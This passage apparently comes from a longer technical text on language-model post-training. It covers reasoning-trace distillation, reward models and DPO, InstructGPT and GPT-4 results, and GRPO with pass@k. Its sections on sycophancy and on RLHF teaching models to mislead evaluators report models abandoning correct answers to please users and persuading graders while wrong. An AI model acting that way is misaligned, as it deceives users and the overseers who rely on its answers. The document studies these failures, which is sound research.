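In 2025 developers began to tune models on reasoning traces, the long series of steps that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used only 1,000 traces in *s1*. They started with 59,029 questions, removed those that either of two Qwen models could already solve, and selected problems from 50 fields, favoring those with long traces. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote the traces. Tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them took 26 minutes with 16 processors.

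They also used budget forcing, which controls how long a model reasons. When the model is about to stop, the software blocks the marker that ends its reasoning and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", and after "Wait" it checked again and found three.

DeepSeek used far more examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes several smaller models distilled from the company's large reasoning model R1, which were trained on about 800,000 examples with no reinforcement learning of their own. Muennighoff and colleagues compare one of these smaller models with s1 and two other open models of the same size. The comparison uses AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition for strong high-school students; MATH-500, a sample of competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

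| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, where s1 started | none reported | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| R1-distilled 32B | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

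Muennighoff and colleagues think s1's tuning activated reasoning that the model already acquired from its pretraining data. Yang later described the ability as latent in the pretrained weights. The best evidence for this view is that the model improved even though a grader judged only 53.6% of the answers in its example traces correct. It probably learned to work at length and check itself, rather than learning particular solutions. Training on all 59,000 examples also gave no clear improvement over training on the selected 1,000.

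But s1 started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, so its ability to reason cannot be credited to pretraining alone. The choice of examples also mattered. Training on 1,000 examples chosen at random gave 36.7% on AIME, compared with 50.0% for the selected 1,000. The difference is four problems out of 30, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The choice of teacher seems to matter as well. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B used the same number of examples, but Sky-T1's came from Qwen's QwQ-32B-Preview and Bespoke-32B's came from R1. Bespoke-32B scored 20 points higher on AIME, though the two recipes may differ in other ways. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the s1 team replaced Gemini's traces with R1's for the improved s1.1 models. If tuning only activated a habit the model already had, a better teacher should make less difference.

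A small number of tuning examples is poor evidence about where an ability came from. *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment on logic puzzles. The researchers improved a model with reinforcement learning, collected about 1,000 of its answers, and tuned the original base model on them. With this supervised tuning alone, the base model reached 82.0% accuracy, equal to that of a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. About 1,000 examples were enough to pass on the improvement, but they came from a model that had already gained it through reinforcement learning.

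Researchers can distinguish elicitation from transfer by giving the original and tuned models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the original model solves a problem 5% of the time and the tuned model 60%, both will almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts, and tuning has only made success more frequent. If the tuned model still solves more problems when k is large, it can reach solutions that the original practically could not.

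In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. They found that the distilled model could solve problems beyond its base model's range, and they attribute this to new reasoning patterns from the teacher. In a related comparison, Muennighoff and colleagues took the most common of up to 64 answers from s1's starting model and found that this did not match s1's performance. But majority voting is a different test, since a correct answer can appear several times among the 64 and still lose the vote.

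*Scale or Reason?* (2025) collects two comparisons of distillation and reinforcement learning on a small model, both from developers' own reports. DeepSeek's model distilled from R1 averaged 71.55 across benchmarks, against 58.45 for its counterpart trained only with reinforcement learning. The French company Mistral found a much smaller gap, 60.71 against 58.91. In DeepSeek's comparison, R1's traces evidently contained useful methods that the small model did not find through its own attempts.

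The evidence suggests that elicitation was the main effect in s1, with some contribution from the teacher. The case for transfer is considerably stronger for the R1-distilled models. They gained something new by Li and Liu's criterion, but R1 already had it, so it came from how DeepSeek trained R1, including the R1-Zero run that applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

### What tuning can damage

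A model can lose knowledge in post-training even when its average score stays the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares answers question by question. It counts a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before a training stage and incorrectly afterwards, and corrects for lucky guesses.

Suppose a model's average score on four-option questions is 70% both before and after tuning, but 12% of the questions changed from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right. Under Harmon and colleagues' correction, guessing explains 3 percentage points (0.30 ÷ 3 × 0.30) of the right-to-wrong changes, which leaves 9% of the questions forgotten.

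They applied this to nearly 30 pairs of models, including R1-distilled ones, on about 100 sets of questions. Instruction tuning and reasoning training from base models usually caused low to moderate forgetting, where moderate means 10% to 20%. Losses were greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge, and gains were mostly in mathematics and logic. Larger models tended to forget less. Some of the measured loss may be a failure to bring out knowledge the model still has. One math model that appeared to forget a great deal often just failed to follow the prompt's instructions, and it sometimes produced random multilingual text.

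Tuning on another model's writing can also harm unrelated abilities. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small Qwen model to show more concern for animal welfare. GPT-4.1 wrote the initial answers, which either GPT-4.1 or the small model then rewrote to make the reasons more explicit. GPT-4.1's rewrites produced a stronger trait than the small model's, but also a larger loss on GPQA, a benchmark unrelated to animal welfare. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered GPQA scores, while rewrites by a larger Qwen model preserved them about as well as the small model's own. This suggests that the damage depends on how far the text is from what the student would write, rather than on how good the teacher is.

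In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, de la Fuente and Conmy recovered most of the lost accuracy by mixing the training data with ordinary questions that the model had answered itself. Sonnet's answers to the same questions did not help. When they instead added the model's own answers only after the main tuning, its GPQA score recovered but the trained behaviour weakened.

These losses are not inevitable. s1 and the R1-distilled model both learned from another model's traces and scored higher on GPQA than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They were trained on extended reasoning, which helps on GPQA, whereas de la Fuente and Conmy were training values and traits. A model may learn to reason better from a teacher while losing something that the chosen benchmarks do not measure.

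Wang and colleagues offer an explanation based on individual tokens. Fitting a token that the pretrained model considers very unlikely requires a large change to the weights, which can disturb other knowledge. Their method multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gave it before tuning, so that unlikely tokens count for less. On medical questions, a Llama model scored 31.4% before tuning, 33.4% after ordinary supervised tuning and 35.8% with this weighting. However, an unlikely token may also be the new fact or unfamiliar step that the example was meant to teach. Wang and colleagues recognise this and propose a second version of the weighting for specialist subjects.

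### Learning from several teachers at once

MiMo-V2-Flash's design, with specialist teachers and a single student, spread in 2026 under the name multi-teacher on-policy distillation. It keeps the teachers but has the student write the text. After each specialist has gone through its own supervised tuning and reinforcement learning, the final distillation has two steps:

1. The student attempts prompts from all the specialists' fields. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the student's current version.
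2. The specialist for the relevant field reads each attempt and calculates how probable it would have found every token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

In a common form of this method, the training signal for a token is log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability). Suppose the student writes "7 × 8 = 54". It gave "54" a probability of 0.30, but the teacher, a mathematics specialist, gives it 0.001. The signal is log(0.001 ÷ 0.30), or about −5.7, and training makes that token much less likely. When both models give a token the same probability, the signal is zero.

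This method gives far more detailed feedback than a single score for a complete answer, which might show only that a solution of several thousand tokens failed. Unlike tuning on finished traces, it also corrects the student in situations that its own mistakes lead to. A student that has only imitated good solutions has had little practice recovering from a bad step. De la Fuente and Conmy's results give some reason to expect less damage to general ability because the student writes the text, but they did not test this method.

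Besides DeepSeek-V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models use the method, according to Lambert. The recipe makes it harder to tell which stage produced an ability. If the student's coding score jumps during the final distillation, the coding specialist may have gained that skill earlier, in reinforcement learning.

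## Human preference feedback

Preference tuning relies on the fact that people can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. Someone who can't write a clear explanation of black holes may still be able to tell which of two explanations is clearer. Preference tuning also gives the model information that supervised tuning lacks, because each comparison contains a worse answer as well as a better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should know about it, but should not repeat it in half of its answers.

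### Turning comparisons into a score

The model, usually after supervised tuning, writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater says which is better. The developer then has to turn thousands of these choices into a score for answers that no rater has seen. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a reward r, and that the probability of a rater preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

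P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change it.

The reward model is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. For each comparison, its training loss is

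loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

r_w is the reward model's score for the answer the rater preferred, r_l is its score for the other answer, and σ is the logistic function, which converts the difference between the two scores into the probability above. If the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.5 and the other 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.731, or 0.313. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.313 and training changes the weights more.

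The formula gives each answer a single score for all raters. Suppose half the raters always choose the shorter of two answers and the other half always choose the longer. The best-fitting difference between the two scores is zero, so the reward model learns to ignore length, even though every rater cares about it.

### Reward minus a penalty

The reward model then supplies the score for reinforcement learning. For a single prompt, the goal is to maximise

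E[r(y)] − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

The first term is the average reward of the tuned model's answers. In the second, p₀ is the starting model, p is the tuned model, and KL is the average of log(p(y) ÷ p₀(y)) over the tuned model's answers. KL is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the tuned model gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under the starting model. The number β sets the weight of this penalty. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because the language model may otherwise collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers.

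The best possible p has a simple form. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, which means that r(y) − β log(p(y) ÷ p₀(y)) must have the same value for every answer the model can give. Rearranging gives

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward.

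Take three possible answers to a prompt, with β set to 0.5:

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.29 | 1 | 7.39 | 2.143 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 54.60 | 0.546 | 0.16 |

Dividing each product by their total, 3.389, gives the last column. C has the highest reward but is still the least common answer because its starting probability was so low. A model that always answered C would get a reward of 2 but a penalty of 0.5 × ln(100), or 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The starting model scores 0.31, and the optimum scores 0.61. With a weaker penalty, at β = 0.25, the final probabilities would be 0.02, 0.34 and 0.64, making C the most common answer.

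An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but a very small one has almost the same effect. If a fourth answer had a reward of 2 and a starting probability of one in a billion, it would end up at about one in 60 million.

This is the clearest mathematical support for the view that later training draws out what the base model already has, because the formula only reweights existing answers. However, with β at 0.05, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by almost 500 million. By Li and Liu's criterion, making a practically unreachable answer common would count as creating a capability. In practice, sampling is usually the limit, since RL can't reinforce an answer the model never produces. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights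 for all prompts, so training on one can change its answers to others.

### Direct preference optimisation

Training a reward model and then running RL against it is complicated and can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut by solving the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log(p(y) ÷ p₀(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. In the example, β log(p ÷ p₀) is 0.39 for answer B and −0.61 for answer A. The gap is 1, exactly the difference between their rewards. The tuned and starting models together therefore contain all the information that a separate reward model would provide, and the developer can train the language model directly on the comparisons with the loss

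loss = −log σ( β log[p(y_w) ÷ p₀(y_w)] − β log[p(y_l) ÷ p₀(y_l)] )

Each training step makes the preferred answer y_w more probable and the rejected answer y_l less probable, with the largest changes on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that comparing each probability with the starting model's serves the same purpose as an explicit penalty term, which the method does not have.

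"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" compared direct preference optimisation with PPO, the standard RL algorithm for the task, on summarising Reddit posts, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred the summaries from direct preference optimisation to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% at best for those from PPO. When human raters compared the two methods directly, they chose direct preference optimisation 58% of the time.

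The two methods have the same objective but can produce different models. Direct preference optimisation normally trains on a fixed set of answer pairs. In RL, the reward model scores new answers throughout training, so the language model can find good answers that are in none of the pairs, as well as bad answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

### What InstructGPT's raters preferred

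OpenAI applied the full procedure to GPT-3 in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the work of about 40 contractors selected with a screening test. They wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to another 33,000. Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which produced 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. A further 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning needed no human labels because the reward model scored the answers.

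Post-training took much less computation than pretraining. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine performing a million billion operations per second for a day. Supervised tuning of the same model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining total. The reward model had only 6 billion parameters, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter version could be unstable.

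The contractors preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose the tuned one 85% of the time. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a good prompt with sample questions and answers. The prompt helped GPT-3 somewhat, but the contractors still preferred the tuned model in 71% of comparisons. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

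One example shows why people could prefer a much smaller model's answers. A prompt in French asked for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with three more writing assignments in French, about other children and other journeys, while the tuned 175-billion-parameter model wrote the story. As with the question about golden retrievers, GPT-3 probably had the ability to answer but continued the prompt instead.

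The result is therefore about usefulness; preference tuning did not make the small model more knowledgeable than the large one. About 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where following the request matters more than specialist knowledge. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the small tuned model did slightly worse than the untuned GPT-3 of the same size. *How models are made*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, also treats the comparison as evidence of helpfulness on one set of prompts, not of general capability.

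Tuning improved more than the style of the larger models' answers. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, such as summarising, the tuned models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The French story is also evidence that the effect spread beyond the training data, more than 96% of which was in English. The tuned models also followed instructions about computer code, which was another small part of the data.

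Tuning also made the models worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Increasing β did not fully fix this and lowered the reward considerably. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning worked better, recovering much of the lost performance without making raters like the answers less.

### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a more direct test of knowledge. OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of a large set of exams to GPT-4's base model and to the version after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The averages were almost identical, but scores on individual exams changed in both directions:

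| Exam | Number of questions | Base model | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AMC 12, a mathematics competition | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| Average of all exams | | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Many of the larger changes come from short exams. The drop in microeconomics was four questions, and the gain on AMC 12 was three.

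OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining. The test was well designed to check this, because the prompts included worked examples with explanations, which showed the base model what to do. But people rarely supply worked examples in ordinary use, so the near-equal average scores are weak evidence of how the base and tuned models compare there. OpenAI did not make the same comparison on essay questions, because its method of collecting the answers probably favoured the tuned model. The near-equal scores also can't be extended to today's reasoning models, because GPT-4's post-training did not include the large-scale reinforcement learning on mathematics and code that came later.

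On TruthfulQA, by contrast, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the tuned model was much better. Questions in this test pair a true answer with a familiar falsehood, such as the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. Both kinds of answer are common in pretraining data, so the base model likely assigns some probability to each, and raters' feedback can easily make the true one more likely. OpenAI did not check whether its tuning data contained questions from the test.

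Post-training made GPT-4 less well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers to which it gives an 80% probability are correct. On a sample of MMLU questions, GPT-4's base model was highly calibrated, but the post-trained model was much less so.

OpenAI does not give a reason, but the formula for the optimum suggests one. Suppose the base model gives an answer a 60% probability, and such answers are right 60% of the time. If the reward model scores that answer 0.5 higher than the only alternative and β is 0.5, the tuned model's probability rises to about 80%, but such answers are still right only 60% of the time. Preference tuning rewards the model for producing the highest-scoring answer, rather than for matching the frequencies in its data as pretraining does.

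### What else the reward model learns

A reward model learns whatever distinguishes the preferred answers in its data, including features the developer did not mean to encourage. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what would happen if someone fired a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The answer began with a statement that the outcome could not be predicted accurately, then listed the factors involved. They suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging, even when the answer was obvious, because their instructions told contractors to reward humility about what one can know.

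Length causes a similar problem. A thorough answer is often longer than a careless one, so a judge who prefers thoroughness will tend to choose longer answers, and a reward model can learn to score length itself. Rafailov and colleagues found that when GPT-4 was asked only which summary better covered the important points, it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. It chose direct preference optimisation over PPO in only 47% of comparisons. When the prompt also asked which summary was more concise, the figure rose to 54%, which made direct preference optimisation the apparent winner and was closer to the 58% among human raters.

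### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, or telling users what they seem to want to hear, is the best-studied of these failures. Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and two versions of Claude. In one test, the assistant answered a factual question and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants sometimes then changed a correct answer to a wrong one, even after stating high confidence in the correct one.

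In another test, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer along with the question, which lowered accuracy by up to 27%. Llama 2 had the largest drop, and GPT-4 was the most robust. The assistants also praised the same argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

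To test whether human preferences could be responsible for sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model given these labels correctly predicted the human choice in 71.3% of new comparisons, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

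Any single feature changed the probability of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, but tuning amplifies small preferences. An answer that wins 56% of comparisons has a reward advantage of 0.24 under the Bradley-Terry formula. With β at 0.1, one of the values Rafailov and colleagues tried, an optimally tuned model's odds of giving that answer rather than the alternative are about 11 times the starting model's. If the starting model flattered the user in one answer out of ten, the tuned model would do so in more than half.

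Real reward models combine many features, and optimisation also amplifies a preference for truth. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also made a less sycophantic version of the reward model by adding a request for truthful answers to the text it scored. Choosing the best of many answers with this version gave more truthful results than choosing with the original, so the original sometimes scored less truthful answers above more truthful ones.

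Preference data thus contributes to sycophancy, but it is probably not the only cause. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 versions of open models from five families, at every stage from base model to release. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained version. Some of those versions had been through supervised tuning only, so preference tuning can't be the sole origin of this behaviour. Example conversations in which an assistant apologises and corrects itself might be enough to teach it. Yao and colleagues also identify a second form of sycophancy with a different origin, and note that earlier researchers had found sycophancy in pretrained models.

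Yao and colleagues found that when a user objected and named an alternative answer, most post-trained models abandoned high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. Reconsidering after an objection would be reasonable if the models gave up their least certain answers first.

A single correction may not fix every kind of sycophancy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed kinds across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier using only the model's text distinguished them with 57.8% accuracy, but they were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity from the fourteenth layer onwards. Perfect separation is easier to achieve when each situation is described by thousands of internal values, so the finding that the three kinds also rely on different attention circuitry is better evidence that they are distinct.

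Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that researchers measure sycophancy in five different ways and do not test how people perceive the answers. An apology after an unfounded objection may strike one user as servile and another as polite. Differences in perception matter for tests of tone and praise, but much less when the model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, which is a failure however the user feels about it. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a publicly released update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering.

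### Answers that convince without being correct

Raters can only reward correctness they can recognise. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is 65%. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that raters approve 60% of them, approval rises to 75% without any increase in accuracy. A developer who looked only at the ratings would conclude that the model had improved.

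*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes experiments on this problem with question answering and programming. Models tuned on an ordinary, imperfect reward learned to exploit weaknesses in human judgement and persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on a perfect reward, given only for correct answers to questions or for programs that passed every test.

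With the perfect reward, correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, training had rewarded the model only for reaching the right answer, not for explaining it well, so its explanations were often unconvincing and evaluators tended to choose "unsure". Either approval or correctness can therefore rise without the other. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' finding that crowd workers often missed confidently worded errors from models that imitated ChatGPT.

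When a task has a definite result, the obvious remedy is to reward that result directly, though users still need an explanation they can follow. A condolence letter or a business plan has no definite result to reward.

### Model judges

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and they go out of date as the model changes. Developers now give much of this work to other models. A judge model receives a prompt, one or more answers and a set of written principles, and returns a preference or a score. Developers can train a reward model on these judgements, build pairs from them for direct preference optimisation, or use them directly as the reward.

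OpenAI used an early form of this for GPT-4. Some contractors had received incomplete instructions on risky requests, and the tuned model sometimes gave dangerous advice and sometimes refused harmless questions, such as where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI wrote a rubric that sorted answers into refusals in the desired style, evasive or rambling refusals, disallowed content, and safe, helpful answers. GPT-4 itself applied the rubric to each answer during reinforcement learning. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests in the desired style and for answering harmless ones helpfully. Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, applied the same general idea to harmlessness, replacing most human harmlessness labels with a short written list of principles.

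By 2026 this had become routine. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning now relies heavily on model graders for tasks whose results a program can't check.

Model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, at least on simple tasks. When Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from their two closest methods, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 67% to 70% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 65% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Many comparisons are therefore close calls, and replacing one rater with a model loses little on any single comparison.

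Over a whole dataset, the difference can be larger. Forty contractors have different tastes, so some of their individual errors cancel out. A single model judge with a slight bias toward long answers will apply it across all of a million comparisons, and tuning will amplify that bias just as it does a human one. A judge from the same family as the model it grades may also share its blind spots.

People's remaining work is mostly to decide what the judge should reward and to check that it does. The wording of the principles has large effects, as the added request for conciseness did with GPT-4 and the request for truthfulness did with Claude 2's reward model. People also have to decide which principles take priority when they conflict, though a judge can then apply that choice consistently. In training InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness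 and harmlessness, but they reversed the order for the final evaluation.

Developers still need human comparisons to find where the model judge goes wrong. A small sample is enough to detect a preference for length, if the raters are competent to judge the answers. For a difficult proof or a medical recommendation, this means hiring specialists and giving them enough time, because a hurried rater could approve the same persuasive mistakes as the model.

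## Reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked

For some tasks, a program can check the answer. The reward is then usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the developer doesn't need a reward model, which can learn to prefer long or flattering answers. One weakness is that the program usually checks only the result, not the reasoning that led to it.

### Learning from a group of attempts

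The standard algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for a mathematics model. PPO, the older algorithm, trains a second network to estimate how well an answer is likely to do. GRPO replaces that estimate with the average result of several attempts at the same problem. One update works like this:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at a problem, often eight. It picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the attempts differ.
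2. A program grades each attempt.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the attempt's advantage.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

For attempt i with reward r_i, the advantage is

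A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (s + ε)

where r̄ is the group's average reward, s is the standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 2.65, so rare successes get a stronger push. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, including the tokens of a mistaken step in a solution that happened to end correctly. GRPO also limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and it often includes the penalty for leaving the starting model that preference tuning uses.

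If all eight attempts fail, the average is zero and so is every advantage, so the model learns nothing from the problem. It also learns nothing when all eight succeed. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time, and one with a 0.1% chance will do so 99% of the time.

The choice of problems therefore matters a great deal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a test of RLVR (RL with verifiable, or checkable, rewards) on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. The researchers sorted training problems by how many of eight attempts the model got right, then trained a separate copy on each group. Before this training, the model averaged 30.9% across five mathematics benchmarks. Training on problems it always solved raised the average to 33.6%, on problems it sometimes solved to 38.1%,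 and on problems it never solved to only 31.9%.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 DeepSeek showed that this method could substantially improve a model without any example answers. It applied GRPO to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with no supervised stage. The reward depended on whether the result was correct and whether the model put its reasoning and answer between the required markers. In DeepSeek's original report, accuracy on a single attempt at AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, the model went back to check its own steps more often, and its answers became much longer. The answers were also hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, which is one reason DeepSeek added a supervised stage when it built R1.

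R1-Zero reached this level without imitating anyone's worked solutions during post-training, but the ability may not have been new. The base model already solved about one problem in six on a single attempt, and researchers have since found that base models sometimes backtrack and check their work without any RL. To find out whether RL extends what a model can do, researchers need to know what the base model could do with many attempts.

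### Pass@k

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A test's pass@k score is the average of this chance over all its problems.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance on every problem in a test. A tuned model has a 60% chance on 80% of the problems and no chance on the rest:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Tuned model |
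|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 48.0% |
| 8 | 14.9% | 79.9% |
| 32 | 47.6% | 80.0% |
| 80 | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 80.0% |

The tuned model does 24 times as well as the base model on a single attempt, but the base model is better for someone who can make 256 attempts and recognise a correct answer, because the tuned model can no longer solve a fifth of the problems.

Running only k attempts gives a noisy estimate of pass@k, so researchers usually run a larger number, n, count the c correct ones, and calculate 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56 ÷ 252, or about 78%.

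In April 2025 Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. Their study, which also covered R1 distillation, compared base models with RL-tuned versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The tuned models did better with one attempt, but with more attempts the base models caught up and then generally overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL, as developers then practised it, made models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, but slightly narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

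The narrowing may occur because RL reinforces whatever succeeds most often, at the expense of rarer approaches that would have solved a few other problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, counted how many different openings a model used across 16 answers to a problem. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged 15.6 and its RL-tuned version 3.2.

Large values of k also give a model more chances to guess correctly. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a pass@256 of about 23%. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems, and for most of these problems they found at least one solution with valid reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a stricter measure, which counts a correct answer only if a judge model also accepts the reasoning, and found that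 the tuned model kept its lead on AIME even at large k. The judge model makes mistakes, but the result still makes the claim that base models overtake tuned ones less certain than the claim that RL improves reliability.

Lucky guesses can also make a model worse during training. The study of problem difficulty includes a geometry problem that the Qwen model occasionally got right by writing only the number 40. When the researchers trained the model on this problem alone, its average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

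### Gains that were already within reach

RL partly improves how a model presents its answers. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewarding correct answers only when they appeared inside a specified wrapper. After a short run, the share of answers that were both correct and properly wrapped rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. When the grader ignored the wrapper, accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, which could be chance. The starting model had, for example, correctly solved a problem about DVDs, getting 7, but left out the wrapper. After another 2,000 training steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy ignoring the wrapper reached 40.8%, so longer training probably did improve the reasoning, though the test set was small.

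Du and colleagues also compared RL with simply putting a few worked examples in the prompt:

| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base model, a few examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| After RL, no examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |

Putting the examples in the prompt, without any training, produced 97% of RL's gain on GSM8K's school-level problems but only 36% on MATH-500's harder competition problems. Elicitation by prompt therefore explains nearly all of the gain only on the easier test.

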